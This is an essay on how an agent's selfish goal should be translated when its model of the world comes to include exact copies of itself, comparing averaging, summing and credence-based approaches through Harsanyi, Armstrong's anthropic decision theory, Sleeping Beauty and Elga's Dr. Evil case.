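All four goals are invariant, but they differ on which outcome is best. The last, the maximum rule, may be the most tempting for an agent that wants to survive. If u is 1 when A survives and 0 when it does not, the maximum rule gives 1 whenever at least one twin survives, while R gives the fraction of twins that survive. Someone who thinks of a copy as a backup would probably choose the maximum rule, and invariance gives no reason against that choice.

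De Blanc's proposed translation is an expected value, so it is linear in the old utility function. But linearity does not rule out a goal about the best-off twin either. His map φ could send (a, b), with certainty, to the old state in which "my payoff" is the larger of a and b, which does not depend on how the twins are labeled.

The dynamics of the model can give a reason to prefer an even split between a and b. Suppose each individual's payoff goes up or down by 1 at every step, depending on its own fair coin toss. In the old model, which has one individual, a payoff of 5 becomes 6 or 4 with equal probability. In the new model, starting from (5, 5), the larger payoff becomes 6 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4, so it does not behave as "my payoff" did in the old model. An even split gives 6 or 4 with equal probability, and it agrees with the old model from every other starting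 pair too. This test is simpler than de Blanc's criterion, which also translates the prediction back, and it gives no reason to prefer any particular split in a world where payoffs never change. Still, it suggests that the case for averaging may rest partly on how the world works, not only on symmetry.

### Does expected utility require linearity?

The best-known way to derive weighted sums from expected utility is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. In it, a planner ranks lotteries on behalf of several people. If the planner and all the people maximise expected utility, and the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is (a condition called *Pareto indifference*), then the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) contains a recent proof. To apply the theorem to the twins,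 we can treat A's and B's selfish goals as the preferences of two people, and the translated goal as the planner's.

The proof in this setting goes roughly as follows. Pareto indifference means that the value of a lottery depends only on A's expected payoff, a, and B's expected payoff, b. Expected utility means that the value of a mixture of lotteries is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. If the possible payoffs vary enough, the value must therefore have the form αa + βb + γ. Invariance then requires α and β to be equal. The theorem does not guarantee that they are positive, so one must also assume that the translated goal favours a gain to the twins.

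The weights are a weak point of the theorem when it is applied to ordinary people. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), a later version can guarantee equal weights only by giving the utility scales cardinal meaning, that is, by treating the size of a unit on each person's scale as significant. Exact twins avoid this difficulty because B's scale matches A's by construction. They may be the only individuals whose utilities we can compare without a further assumption.

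The payoffs in the theorem are utilities, not necessarily amounts of money. If A used to value x units of a resource at √x, the translated goal is (√a + √b)/2. It gives (9, 1) and (4, 4) the same value, 2, although the first contains ten units and the second eight. A goal that is linear in utilities can therefore still strongly favor equal shares of the resource.

But expected utility alone does not support linearity. Suppose that in one lottery a coin decides which one of the twins survives, and in another it decides whether both live or both die. Each twin has an even chance of surviving in both lotteries, so Pareto indifference requires the translated goal to rank the lotteries equally, as the average does. An agent with the goal "at least one of us survives" prefers the first lottery, which is certain to achieve that goal, to the second, which has only a 1/2 chance. This agent also maximises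 expected utility, but with a different utility function.

So the support has to come from Pareto indifference, which is harder to defend here than in economics. A planner serves several people and has some reason to ignore distinctions that matter to none of them, whereas the twin is translating a single goal. It could argue that the two lotteries are equally good under either reading of "me", so the translated goal should rank them equally too. But the old model had only one individual, so the old goal could not determine whether it matters that two twins live or die together. This seems to call for a new value judgment, as does the question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

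*A Story of Consistency* (2023) gives another derivation with the same weakness. It proves that the utilitarian rule is the only one that always gives a recommendation and satisfies anonymity, unanimity, continuity and a condition about coin tosses. The coin-toss condition requires that an option recommended in each of two situations also be recommended when a coin decides between them, with options judged by each person's expected utility. Suppose option X pays (10, 0) after heads and (0, 10) after tails, while option Y pays (6, 6) either way. A rule that favours the best-off twin recommends X after either result. But the expected payoffs from X are (5, 5), so the rule recommends Y before the toss and violates the condition. An agent can avoid this by looking for the larger payoff *after* the coin lands, which makes X worth 10 in both cases. It is inconsistent only if it has to judge a gamble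 by each twin's expected payoff, which again assumes Pareto indifference.

Others reject the expected-utility half of Harsanyi's theorem. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists Peter Diamond's 1967 reply to Harsanyi among the works on distributional equity. Diamond argued that tossing a coin for a prize can seem fairer than giving it to one person, even if either person's having it would be equally good. Under R, the outcomes (10, 0) and (0, 10) are worth 5 each, and so is a coin toss between them. A twin that prefers the toss because it gives both a chance cannot be maximising the expected value of any invariant goal.

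### Symmetric rules and lopsided states

R averages only over exact symmetries of the model. If the model records any difference between the twins, however small, such as a crack in one twin's wall or a sensor channel that only A has, the swap is no longer in G and A's own payoff regains its full weight.

Averaging can change the value of a state only if the state is lopsided. If every symmetry leaves w unchanged, every term in the sum is u(w), so (Ru)(w) = u(w). That is why (6, 6) was worth 6 to A before and after averaging. In a deterministic world where the twins start in mirror-image positions and run the same program, no lopsided state ever arises, so the selfish goal and the average assign the same value to everything that happens. They also assign the same value to any gamble that gives mirror-image states equal chances. For example, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is worth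 5 under either goal. Once the coin has landed and A has the ten, the state is worth 10 under the selfish goal but still 5 under the average.

A world with symmetric laws can still have an asymmetric starting state. Zhou and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in a simulation of shear flow, where layers of fluid slide past one another. The equations and boundary conditions were symmetric but the particular initial conditions were not, and averaging did not improve the predictions. If A and B start out unequal, whether they are twins depends on the definition of symmetry. Treutlein and colleagues require a symmetry to preserve the probabilities of the starting states, so A and B are not twins if the model specifies that A starts rich and B starts poor. De Blanc's finite state models specify no starting state. If we extend them to several agents in the same form, A and B are still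 twins however unequally they start, and A's goal still becomes an average. The argument is much easier to accept with the first definition, because an agent that has always been richer than its "twin" can easily tell the two apart.

### Infinitely many symmetries

A model with finitely many states has finitely many symmetries, so R always exists for de Blanc's models. Some infinite groups also allow a uniform average. The rotations of a circle are infinite in number, but their angles fill a finite range, and one can spread a total weight of 1 evenly over it. Groups of this kind are *compact*. Each has exactly one such even spread, the *Haar measure*, which Elesedy and Zaidi describe as the uniform distribution on the group. With λ for the Haar measure, the sum becomes an integral:

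(Ru)(w) = ∫ u(gw) dλ(g)

One of the paper's examples is a plane that can be rotated about a fixed point. After averaging over all rotations, a function can depend only on the distance from that point. If an agent's goal is to go as far north as possible, the averaged goal is zero everywhere, because no direction in such a world is special.

The uniqueness proof needs extra care here, because a linear rule that can be exchanged with every finite sum need not be exchangeable with an integral. A result in *Topological Invariant Means on Locally Compact Groups* (2021) implies that the Haar average is not the only invariant average on the circle, although it is the only one for rotations in three or more dimensions. The other averages on the circle differ only on discontinuous functions, so they matter little for most goals one would want to state.

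The problem is more serious for infinite groups that are not compact. For example, a world might contain an endless row of twins, one for each whole number, and have a symmetry that shifts everybody along by one place. Equal weights on these twins cannot add up to one, because the total is infinite if each weight is positive and zero if each weight is zero. One could average over only the nearest thousand twins, but that requires choosing a twin to measure from. Zhou and colleagues note that choosing such a window generally favours one region of the group, and the result is usually not invariant.

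A weaker kind of average may still exist. An *invariant mean* assigns a number to every bounded function. It is linear, nonnegative for nonnegative functions, equal to 1 for the constant function 1, and unaffected by the symmetries. Groups that have an invariant mean are called *amenable*, and the shifts of the row form such a group. If the twins' payoffs alternate between 0 and 1, every invariant mean gives 1/2. But if ten twins with a payoff of 1 are followed by a hundred with 0, then a thousand with 1, and so on forever, some invariant means give 0, others give 1, and others give values in between. By a theorem in *Uniformly finite homology and amenable groups* (2013), an infinite amenable group G has exactly 2^(2^|G|) invariant means. For the row of twins, that is a larger infinity than the number of points on a line. The agent would have to pick one arbitrarily, but the procedure was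 meant to avoid arbitrary choices.

An invariant mean also gives no weight to any single twin. If one twin had a positive weight, all of them would have the same weight, and the weights of enough twins would add up to more than the total of 1. So A would not care what happened to itself, or to any finite number of its twins, unless infinitely many others were affected too.

Some of this affects every invariant goal, not only averages. Suppose every twin from position 1 onwards has a payoff of 1, and the rest have 0. Shifting the pattern by one place gives the twin at position 0 a payoff of 1 too. That twin is better off and nobody is worse off, but an invariant goal must give both states the same value because they are related by a symmetry. Economists run into similar conflicts when they rank the welfare of infinitely many generations. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations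 Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) proves that no complete ranking can respect all rearrangements of an infinite population and also count every gain that makes nobody worse off. A ranking is sometimes possible if it only has to count gains that reach everybody, or almost everybody. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) shows that a numerical ranking of this kind exists exactly when the possible payoffs contain no subset ordered like the negative and positive whole numbers. Such a ranking therefore exists for a finite list of payoffs, but not when payoffs can be any number from 0 to 1.

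Some groups have no invariant mean. *Applications of operator spaces to abstract harmonic analysis* gives the free group on two generators as probably the easiest example. One can picture this group as an endless tree with a twin at every junction, where four edges meet. From any one twin, the others lie along four separate branches. A symmetry can shift one branch so that it and the opposite branch together cover the whole tree. Under an invariant mean, shifting a branch doesn't change its weight, so these two branches must have a combined weight of at least 1, and so must the other two. But the four branches don't overlap, so their combined weight can be at most 1. The twins' payoffs therefore have no invariant average.

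## Should the twins' interests be averaged or added?

The Reynolds operator gives each of n twins a weight of 1/n. An agent could instead give each twin a weight of 1 and pursue the sum of their payoffs. If the number of twins is fixed, this doesn't change what the agent does. The sum is n times the average in every state, so every lottery's expected value is multiplied by n and the ranking of lotteries stays the same.

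Averaging the twins' interests can lead to different choices than adding them if the agent also cares about something impersonal, or if the number of twins differs between possible worlds.

### Goals that are only partly selfish

Suppose A's goal is a + f, where a is its own payoff and f is the number of hectares of forest. The forest stays the same when the twins change places, so f is invariant and averaging leaves it unchanged. If A instead adds up the n twins' versions of the whole goal, the forest is counted n times. The sum is n times the average, so it ranks everything in the same way. But if A sums only the selfish part and counts the forest once, the twins' payoffs have n times as much weight against the forest as they have under averaging.

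With 1,000 twins, averaging and summing can lead to opposite choices. Suppose A can either get one unit for every twin or save ten hectares of forest. Before it knew about the twins, A would have saved the forest, because 10 is more than 1. It still does if it averages, but if it sums, it compares 1,000 with 10 and chooses the units. Now suppose A can either get one unit for a single twin or save half a hectare. The old A would have taken the unit. A still does if it sums, but if it averages, it values the unit at only 0.001 and saves the forest. So averaging keeps A's old tradeoff between units and hectares for benefits that all the twins receive, while summing keeps it for benefits that one twin receives. In a model with only one individual, these benefits were the same, so the old goal doesn't determine whether A should average or sum.

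The condition that a translation should leave invariant goals alone does favour averaging. Suppose an agent already cares about A, B and the forest, so its goal is a + b + f, which is invariant. A linear rule that turns a into a + b must, by symmetry, also turn b into a + b, so it turns this goal into 2a + 2b + f. This doubles the agent's concern for the twins relative to the forest for no reason. A rule that made an exception for a + b would not be linear.

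### Sleeping Beauty and the price of a coupon

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) compares agents with different goals using Adam Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem, a well-known puzzle in which the number of twins varies. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day, and put her back to sleep that evening. After heads, they never wake her again. After tails, they erase her memory of Monday with a drug and wake her on Tuesday, again without telling her the day. In Nick Bostrom's incubator variant, nobody exists at the start. A machine creates one person after heads and two after tails, in separate but identical rooms, so a person has a twin only after tails.

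Philosophers usually ask what probability Sleeping Beauty should give to heads when she wakes. *Halfers* answer 1/2 and *thirders* answer 1/3. Armstrong instead asks what is the most she should pay, each time she wakes, for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. He assumes that her utility is linear in money.

Sleeping Beauty cannot tell her awakenings apart, so she will make the same decision at each one. Armstrong assumes that she can commit on Sunday to a later decision, as long as her later selves remember the commitment and share her preferences. The incubator variant has no Sunday on which to commit, so he adds a principle of *irrelevant outside details*: how the agents came to exist should not affect their decision if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same.

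Suppose everyone who wakes buys the coupon at price x. After heads, one person loses x. After tails, two people gain 1 − x each. The expected values are

Sum: ½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

Average: ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x

An agent that wants to maximise the sum should pay up to £2/3, because two people profit after tails and only one loses after heads. An agent that wants to maximise the average should pay up to £1/2. A third agent, which wants only paperclips and spends all its winnings on them, should also pay up to £2/3, because the winnings from both purchases go towards paperclips. Its goal is already invariant, so it needs no rule for combining the twins' interests.

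*Anthropic decision theory* extends this approach to agents that are not identical. Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach, and calls it *self-confirming* if the agents make it true by believing it. For two copies, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" is not, because copies that believe it still reason the same way and reach the same decision. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do likewise. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities that an outsider would assign to the possible worlds. These are 1/2 each for heads and tails, so the difference in price comes entirely from the goals.

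Sleeping Beauty's price under averaging also depends on who is in the average. If she averages over Ω other people as well, Armstrong finds that her price rises towards £2/3 as Ω grows. Solving his expressions for the price gives (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which is 1/2 with no outsiders and about 0.65 with ten. The price rises because an extra person hardly changes the size of a large population, so gains to two people count almost twice as much as a gain to one. The orbit average excludes outsiders because no symmetry maps Sleeping Beauty onto them, so its price stays at £1/2.

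### Two ways to be selfish

Armstrong's selfish agents care about themselves but not about their copies. To define their goals, he gives the two possible people different names, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, with equal probability for each, and if it lands tails, both exist.

A *physically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so she is indifferent to what happens in a world where only Snow White exists. A *psychologically selfish* Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but in a world with only one person she cares about that person, whichever of the two it is. The names come from theories that base personal identity on physical or psychological continuity, though Armstrong uses them only as labels for preferences. His table gives the value of each world if everyone buys at price x. The last two rows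 follow from it.

| World | Probability | Sum | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3x/2 | ½ − x | ½ − 3x/4 | ½ − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

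The psychologically selfish agent's utility equals the twins' average in every world. The physically selfish agent's expected utility is exactly half the expected sum, so it pays the same price as an agent that adds the twins' interests.

The Reynolds operator makes the connection closer, although Armstrong does not use it. Exchanging Sleeping Beauty and Snow White throughout the model also exchanges the two heads worlds. The physically selfish goal gives these worlds the values −x and 0, so its orbit average gives each of them −x/2. The orbit average after tails is 1 − x, so in every world it is half the sum of the payoffs. The orbit average of the psychologically selfish goal is instead the average payoff of the people who exist.

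The Reynolds operator can produce either answer when the number of twins varies. It always divides by the number of twins who *could* exist, which is two here. If the original goal assigns zero value to worlds without the agent, the operator ranks outcomes as the sum does. If the goal applies to whichever twin exists, the operator returns the ordinary average. The choice between averaging and summing therefore depends partly on how the agent values worlds without itself. A goal defined in a model with a single individual who always exists doesn't cover such worlds, so the agent cannot use its old goal to make the choice.

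Selfish copies can't reach these prices by relying on Sunday's commitment, because each wants the gains for herself and so their preferences differ. Armstrong therefore needs a third principle, *irrelevant inside details*, under which agents should make the same decisions in two situations if the setup, the possible linked decisions and each agent's utility under each of those decisions are the same. Psychological selfishness and averaging would differ if only one twin bought a coupon, but identical copies can't reach that outcome, so it doesn't count under the principle. The physically selfish agent matches the sum only in expectation, which the wording of the principle does not quite cover.

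Armstrong accepts that a causal decision theorist, who counts only what her own choice causes, could object to linked decisions. If she treats her copy's choice as fixed, then after tails her purchase raises her own payoff by 1 − x but the average by only half as much, so selfishness and averaging give her different decision problems. Armstrong replies that even a causal decision theorist would want others, including her own future copies, to follow the principle, and that selfish agents could regard it as a mutually beneficial deal. This explains why they would want everybody to accept the deal, but it gives a selfish causal decision theorist less reason to keep to it once she is awake in her room.

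An earlier version of Armstrong's argument gave 1/2 as the only price for selfish agents. Beluga argued in the LessWrong post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* that they should pay 2/3. Beluga imagined a gnome in each of the incubator's two cells before the coin toss. When a human appears in its cell, the gnome adopts the human's goal. A gnome doesn't know which cell it is in, so it has four equally likely cases: either cell, with heads or tails. A human appears in three of these cases, and two of the three are tails. A gnome that sees a human should therefore give tails a probability of 2/3 and advise paying up to that price. The gnome exists whichever way the coin lands, so it can reach this conclusion with ordinary probability theory.

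But the gnome cares about nothing if no human appears in its cell, even though there is then a human in the other cell, so the argument assumes physical selfishness. A commenter on the post wrote several goals, including selfishness and hatred of the other person, as formulas about the money in each cell. Only the sum and the average stayed the same when the cells changed places. Invariance therefore rules out the selfish goal but doesn't settle whether to add or average.

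Beluga then argued against the gnome from an egoist's point of view. If the coin had landed differently, this cell might have held someone else, and the egoist has no more reason to identify with that person than with the person in the other cell. Two possible futures of one person at least share a past self, but the people the incubator might create do not. This egoist decides as an averager would and pays at most 1/2. Beluga asked whether both kinds of egoist might be coherent.

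Armstrong came to think that the two kinds of selfishness are equally good. Using a case with twins called Jack and Roger, he argued that it is a badly posed question which agent is really selfish. Our ordinary idea of selfishness applies to worlds where each person has a single line of future selves, and both kinds agree there. They differ only in how they extend the idea to stranger worlds. (He also thinks selfishness is unstable, because agents that can redefine it will want to.) This seems right, but two definitions can agree on every familiar case without being equally good. "An atom with six protons" and "an atom with six protons and six neutrons" both fit the carbon atoms a chemist meets most often, but chemists have good reasons to prefer the first. To show that no kind of selfishness is better than another, one would have to show that there are no similar reasons to prefer one of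 them.

### Worlds with few twins and worlds with many

The coupon benefits every twin who buys it, but averaging has a stranger effect on benefits that go to only one twin. *Average utilitarianism* is the view that a world's value is the average lifetime welfare of everyone in it. Tarsney (2021) argues in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* that this view gives great weight to worlds with few people, because a benefit to one person changes the average much more in a small population than in a large one.

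Tarsney's example is Ava, an average utilitarian who is almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁸ beings with welfare, but gives a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the hypothesis that she is the only one. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. If the others exist, the gift raises average welfare by 10⁻¹². If only Ava exists, taking the unit raises the average by 1. Weighted by its probability, that is an expected gain of 10⁻⁹, so taking the unit is about a thousand times better in expectation. Tarsney credits Caspar Oesterheld with noticing the problem in a 2017 blog post, and points out that it arises whenever an average utilitarian is unsure how large the population is, even if she rules out solipsism.

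Suppose an agent gives a probability of 99% to being one of 1,000 twins and 1% to having no twins. Under averaging, a benefit of 10 to one individual is worth 10 if that individual has no twins, but only 0.01 if it is one of 1,000. Multiplied by the probabilities, these values become 0.1 and about 0.01. If the agent can either take one unit for itself or give some units to another twin, it should give only if the other twin gets more than about eleven. A 1% chance of being alone therefore restores much of the selfishness that averaging was supposed to remove.

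However, this calculation assumes that only one twin gets to choose. If all 1,000 twins are in the same situation and reason alike, they all take the benefit or all give it away. When every twin takes 10, the average rises by 10, just as it would if the agent were alone. If each gives to a neighbour, each also receives from one, so giving is better once it produces more than 1/0.99 units, or about 1.01. Tarsney's problem therefore disappears for benefits that every twin receives, but remains for unequal ones, such as a prize placed by chance in one twin's room.

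| | 10 to an agent with no twins | 10 to one of 1,000 twins | 10 to each of 1,000 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 10,000 |

Summing has the opposite problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a world with 1,000 twins and a 99% chance of a world with one individual. Under summing, a benefit to one twin counts the same in both worlds, but a benefit to everyone counts a thousand times more in the crowded world. If everyone can buy a coupon that pays £1 in the crowded world, an agent that averages should pay up to a penny. An agent that sums should pay up to about 91 pence, because a thousand people will collect if the coupon pays. Beluga acknowledges that a selfish agent whose price is 2/3 seems committed to betting at extreme odds on a very large universe without empirical evidence, but does not consider this a strong objection.

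Teruji Thomas has suggested a compromise, which Tarsney discusses: divide the expected total welfare by the expected number of people. If the agent's choice does not affect how many twins there are, the divisor is the same for every option, so this rule ranks the options as the sum does. It gives Sleeping Beauty a price of £2/3. But it can rank an option higher even though that option has a lower average in every state. Tarsney's counterexample has two equally likely states. Lottery L₁ gives one person 10 in the first state and nine people 20 each in the second. Lottery L₂ gives nine people 11 each in the first state and one person 21 in the second. L₂ has the higher average in both states, but Thomas's rule scores L₁ at 19 and L₂ at only 12.

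If the agent can change the number of twins, summing requires information that the old goal did not contain. Suppose an agent can stay alone with a payoff of 10, or make a copy of itself so that both get 9. The sum is 10 if it stays alone and 18 if it makes the copy, so it makes the copy. Subtracting 9 from every payoff would not have affected any choice in the old model, because adding a constant to every payoff never changes which lottery has the higher expected utility. But here it changes the sums to 1 and 0, so the agent stays alone. To use the sum, the agent has to decide what payoff makes a twin's existence neither good nor bad. The commenter on Beluga's post noted a related problem for selfish agents, that the constant they assign to worlds without themselves starts to matter once they can affect the probability that they exist.

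Ranking outcomes by average payoff doesn't depend on where zero is. The average is 10 without the copy and 9 with it, and subtracting 9 from both leaves the order unchanged. But averaging favours removing any twin whose payoff is below average. If A has 10 and B has 4, removing B raises the average from 7 to 10, even though nobody's payoff has gone up.

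## Does not knowing which twin one is lead to the same goal?

An agent can arrive at the twins' average payoff without changing its goal at all. Suppose it knows that the world is in state w and that it is one of n twins, but not which one. It is still completely selfish, so if it is twin i, the state is worth vᵢ(w) to it. If it has the same *credence*, or degree of belief, in being each of them, its expected utility is

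(1/n) Σ vᵢ(w), summed over all n twins.

This is also the formula for the orbit average, so an egoist who cannot tell whether it is A or B chooses (6, 6) over (10, 0).

Ignorance also justifies the linearity that averaging over symmetries required, which nothing in the old goal supported. An ignorant egoist's expected utility is by definition a weighted sum of the twins' payoffs, so the egoist has no reason to use the best-off twin's payoff instead. But the agent needs a reason to give equal credence to being each twin, and the result holds only while it doesn't know which twin it is.

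If the agent doesn't know how many twins there are, it must also weight each possible world w by its credence P(w). If w contains n_w twins, the agent's expected utility is the sum over worlds of P(w) · (1/n_w) Σ vᵢ(w). Whether it maximises the average or the sum now depends on its credences. A halfer in Sleeping Beauty's position uses the coin's odds for P(w), and so maximises the average. A thirder multiplies each world's odds by the number of awakenings in it, which cancels the 1/n_w, and so maximises the sum. For the coupon at price x, the thirder's expected gain is ⅓(−x) + ⅔(1 − x) = ⅔ − x, so she pays up to £2/3.

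### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Economists used this formula long before anyone applied it to copies of an agent. Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, sketched an argument in which someone judges a society without knowing what their place in it will be. The theorem about the planner and Pareto indifference comes from Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Mongin and Pivato (2018) find in both papers the idea of building a measure of social welfare from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk. But Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, treat the planner and the ignorant observer as separate defences of utilitarianism, alongside one based on the separability of social welfare into individual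 utilities.

According to Heath (1988), Harsanyi stipulates that the observer has an equal chance of taking the place of any member of society and must judge each place by the utility function of the person who occupies it. The observer therefore values a society of m people at 1/m times the sum of their utilities.

The stipulation about utility functions carries over easily to exact twins, because their scales match, but the stipulation about equal chances is harder to transfer. According to Heath, it is meant to make judgments impersonal, so that nobody can tailor them to their own circumstances. Harsanyi can stipulate it because he wants to know how someone would judge from an impartial position. An egoist wants to know what is good for itself, and it can't stipulate that it doesn't know who it is. If it knows that it is A, the observer's ranking is what it would have wanted in another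 situation. If it doesn't know, it still needs a reason to think it is equally likely to be A or B.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga gives such a reason in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force tells him, in a message he knows to be truthful, that it has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and Dup is reading the same message. The Force will torture Dup if Dup does not surrender within ten minutes.

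Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to his duplicate, Dup. But Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and so should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. His beliefs about who he is have changed, but his values haven't.

Elga states his principle, INDIFFERENCE, in terms of centred worlds, in which he marks a time as well as an individual. Two centred worlds are *similar* if they differ at most in the marked individual or time and represent subjectively indistinguishable predicaments. INDIFFERENCE is the principle that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. It does not compare individuals in different possible worlds, so it doesn't require anyone to give half their credence to being a brain in a vat unless they believe that such a brain actually exists and has experiences just like theirs.

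The argument for INDIFFERENCE uses a coin with a 10% chance of heads. While a man named Al sleeps, researchers toss the coin and then duplicate him, whichever way it lands. When he wakes, he might be Al or the duplicate, and the coin might have landed heads or tails. Write HA for "heads, and I am Al", TD for "tails, and I am the duplicate", and so on. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences:

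1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. His credence in heads, on the supposition that he is Al, should also be 10%, because the toss has no influence on the duplication.
3. His credence in heads, on the supposition that either HA or TD is true, should be 10% too.

By the second and third claims, TA and TD are each nine times as probable as HA, so they are equally probable. Since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. HA is then 5%, which leaves 5% for HD. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 50%.

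The argument depends on the third claim, which Elga defends with a variant in which only one of the two wakes up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga holds that waking up with memories of being Al gives Al no evidence about how the coin landed, because he knew in advance that somebody would wake up with those memories in either case.

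Elga is not entirely comfortable with the conclusion about Dr. Evil. If it is right, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his station with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same subjective state as him, and arranging for them to be tortured if they surrendered. He would then have been confident that he was one of them, and would have refused to surrender. The Force could have responded by creating thousands of brains, and he could have responded with millions.

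### Ignorance without equal odds

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accepts that Al has no reason to favour either hypothesis about who he is, but denies that this makes them equally probable. He takes a distinction between risk and uncertainty from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player has good reason to assign a precise probability to each slot, but nobody has a comparable reason to assign one to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that Al's question about his identity is a matter of uncertainty, like the nuclear attack, and that INDIFFERENCE treats it as a matter of risk, like roulette.

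Weatherson objects to the coin argument that waking up may make a risky proposition uncertain. He compares it to a case in which Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane knows nothing about horses. At first she can give each result of the die a probability of 1/6. Then she hears Mack celebrating, so she knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. She is now as uncertain about the die as she is about the race. Similarly, whoever wakes in Elga's variant learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. He has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to leave it at exactly 10%.

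Weatherson represents uncertainty by a *set* of probability functions, and only the set as a whole has to be symmetric between the duplicates. With two duplicates, the credences in being one must span the same range as the credences in being the other, which could be [0.4, 0.6] or even [0, 1]. With more duplicates, any rearrangement of them must turn each function in the set into one that is also in the set. This is the looser kind of symmetry that Xie and Smidt used for their networks.

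Such a set does not lead to an average. If A's credence in being A ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, its expected payoff from (10, 0) ranges from 4 to 6. Compared with (4.5, 4.5), that is better on some credences and worse on others, whereas the orbit average ranks (10, 0) first, at 5 to 4.5. If the range is [0, 1], the expected payoff from any outcome extends from the worse-off twin's payoff to the better-off twin's. A cautious agent that judges each option by its lowest expected value then pursues the payoff of the worst-off twin, and a bold one that uses the highest pursues the payoff of the best-off. So the rivals to averaging come back as attitudes to uncertainty. (These consequences for selfish twins are not in Weatherson's paper.)

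He also argues that INDIFFERENCE has trouble with infinitely many duplicates. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and gives each a serial number. Under INDIFFERENCE, her credence in having any particular number must be zero, yet she is certain that she has one of them. This violates *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. The orbit average failed on an endless row of twins for the same reason.

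The mere possibility of infinitely many duplicates causes trouble, even if its probability is zero. In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus on a six. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates, and rolls again for the pair. After each release he makes a new batch twice as large, and if a six never comes up, he tortures everybody. Whichever duplicate Odysseus is, the die seems to give him a 1/6 chance of torture. But the victims are always more than half of the total. They are one out of one if the game ends after the first batch, two out of three after the second, and four out of seven after the third. By INDIFFERENCE, his chance of torture is therefore more than 1/2, however many batches there are.

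Caring about the average duplicate also differs from ordinary self-interest in this case. An agent that minimises the average duplicate's suffering considers the game worse than a 50% chance of torture, while an egoist who trusts the die considers it a one-in-six risk.

None of this refutes INDIFFERENCE for a known, finite number of twins, and Weatherson does not claim to have a conclusive argument against it. Equal credence is a natural choice for A and B, but it is an assumption about rational belief that doesn't follow from the model's symmetry.

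### What happens when a twin learns who it is

Suppose a fair coin puts a red card in one twin's room and a blue card in the other's. The twins must choose either to give 10 to the twin with the red card and nothing to the other, or to give 6 to each. The rules are still symmetric, because either twin could have got either card.

Before it looks at its card, a selfish twin with equal credences values the unequal option at 5 and the equal one at 6. If it then sees a red card, the values become 10 and 6, so it now prefers the unequal option. With a translated goal, it would still value the options at 5 and 6 even though it knows which card it holds, because that goal doesn't depend on the card.

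The two routes also differ in the weights they allow. Elga mentions an intermediate view, which he credits to Jim Pryor, that Al's memories still give him some evidence that he is Al, so his credence in being Al should be slightly above one half. On a stronger view of this kind, a twin might have a credence of 0.7 in being A, and would then value (10, 0) at 7 and prefer it to (6, 6). Such credences are coherent, but the Reynolds operator rules them out because it gives every twin in the orbit the same weight.

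The symmetry argument and INDIFFERENCE also do not always group the same individuals together. Dr. Evil is on the moon and Dup is in a laboratory, so no symmetry of a detailed model exchanges them. The symmetry argument therefore leaves Dr. Evil's selfishness unchanged, although by INDIFFERENCE he should think that he may well be Dup. Conversely, the holders of the red and blue cards belong to one orbit but can tell their predicaments apart.

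Another of Weatherson's cases shows that subjective indistinguishability doesn't even divide individuals into separate groups. A thousand duplicates sit in rooms whose colours change so gradually around the colour circle that nobody can distinguish neighbouring rooms, though green and red are easy to tell apart. Orbits cannot overlap like this, because if one symmetry maps A to B and another maps B to C, applying one after the other maps A to C. Weatherson thinks Elga could repair his definition, but the repaired definition would still not define symmetry.

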